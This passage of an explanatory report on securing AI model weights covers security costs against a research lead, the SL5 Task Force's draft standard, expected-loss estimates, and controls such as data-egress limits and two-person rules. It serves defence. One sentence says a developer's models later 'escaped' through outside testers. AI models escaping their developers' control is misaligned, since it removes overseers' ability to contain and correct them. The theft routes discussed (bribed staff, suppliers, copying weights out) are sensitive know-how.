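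Developers worry that security will slow their research, though nobody has measured by how much. As a hypothetical example, if security made a developer's research 10% slower than a rival's, a six-month lead would disappear in five years. At 25% slower, it would disappear in two. A developer that believes its lead protects the public might therefore reject a defence that it could easily afford.

Most of these estimates come from people who want developers to reach the higher levels. They have little reason to exaggerate the cost, though they may overstate the urgency.

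#### Preparing without switching everything on

Thiergart and colleagues lead the SL5 Task Force, which brings together security staff from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Their draft standard concentrates on what takes longest, such as secure buildings, hardware and a programme for vetting staff. Security features in AI chips take years to develop, so developers have to ask for them while manufacturers are still designing the chips.

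This approach gives the developer an option, much like Gordon's, but the developer has to spend some money early to keep it open. Suppose the developer starts building defences when a model crosses a threshold. As in the earlier example, there is a 50% chance that a capable thief exists, such a thief succeeds in 20% of undefended periods, and a theft causes a loss of 200. If a period is six months and the defences take five years to build, the expected loss during construction is about 89. If earlier preparation has cut the construction time to six months, the expected loss is 20.

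The preparation is therefore worth about 69 to a developer that is certain to build such a model, and still about 17 to one with a one-in-four chance of building it. A capability threshold is a good trigger for switching defences on, but if the defences take years to build, work on them has to begin at an earlier threshold.

### The risk of defending the wrong routes

Early spending may still go to the wrong places. The defender in Böhme and Moore's model buys few defences at the start for this reason, and Anthropic's security drive in 2026 overlooked the outside testers through whom its models later escaped. A developer that spends five years on a secure building could still lose its weights through a supplier or a bribed engineer.

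Some controls work against many routes of theft. A thief who steals a password, bribes an employee or tampers with a supplier's software still has to get the weights out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because their size makes them hard to move secretly and impossible to memorise. A limit on outgoing data takes advantage of that size, and the developer doesn't have to guess how a thief will get in.

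Anthropic introduced a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave its systems as part of ASL-3. It hopes eventually to lower the limit enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught, even after breaking into much of the company's network. To set the limit, Anthropic had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect other problems. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit around the machines that hold the weights, so that it still works if the software defences fail.

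A developer can impose a loose limit early and tighten it later, so imposing one is less of a gamble than constructing a building. But a strict limit restricts the developer's own work. Under the draft SL5 standard, anyone moving more data between secure sites than the limit allows would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, and they have asked for ideas for avoiding this problem.

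A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a drive either, so the draft standard also calls for two people to approve critical operations and accompany each other in the most sensitive areas. Research secrets need separate protection, because a valuable one may be only a few lines of code.
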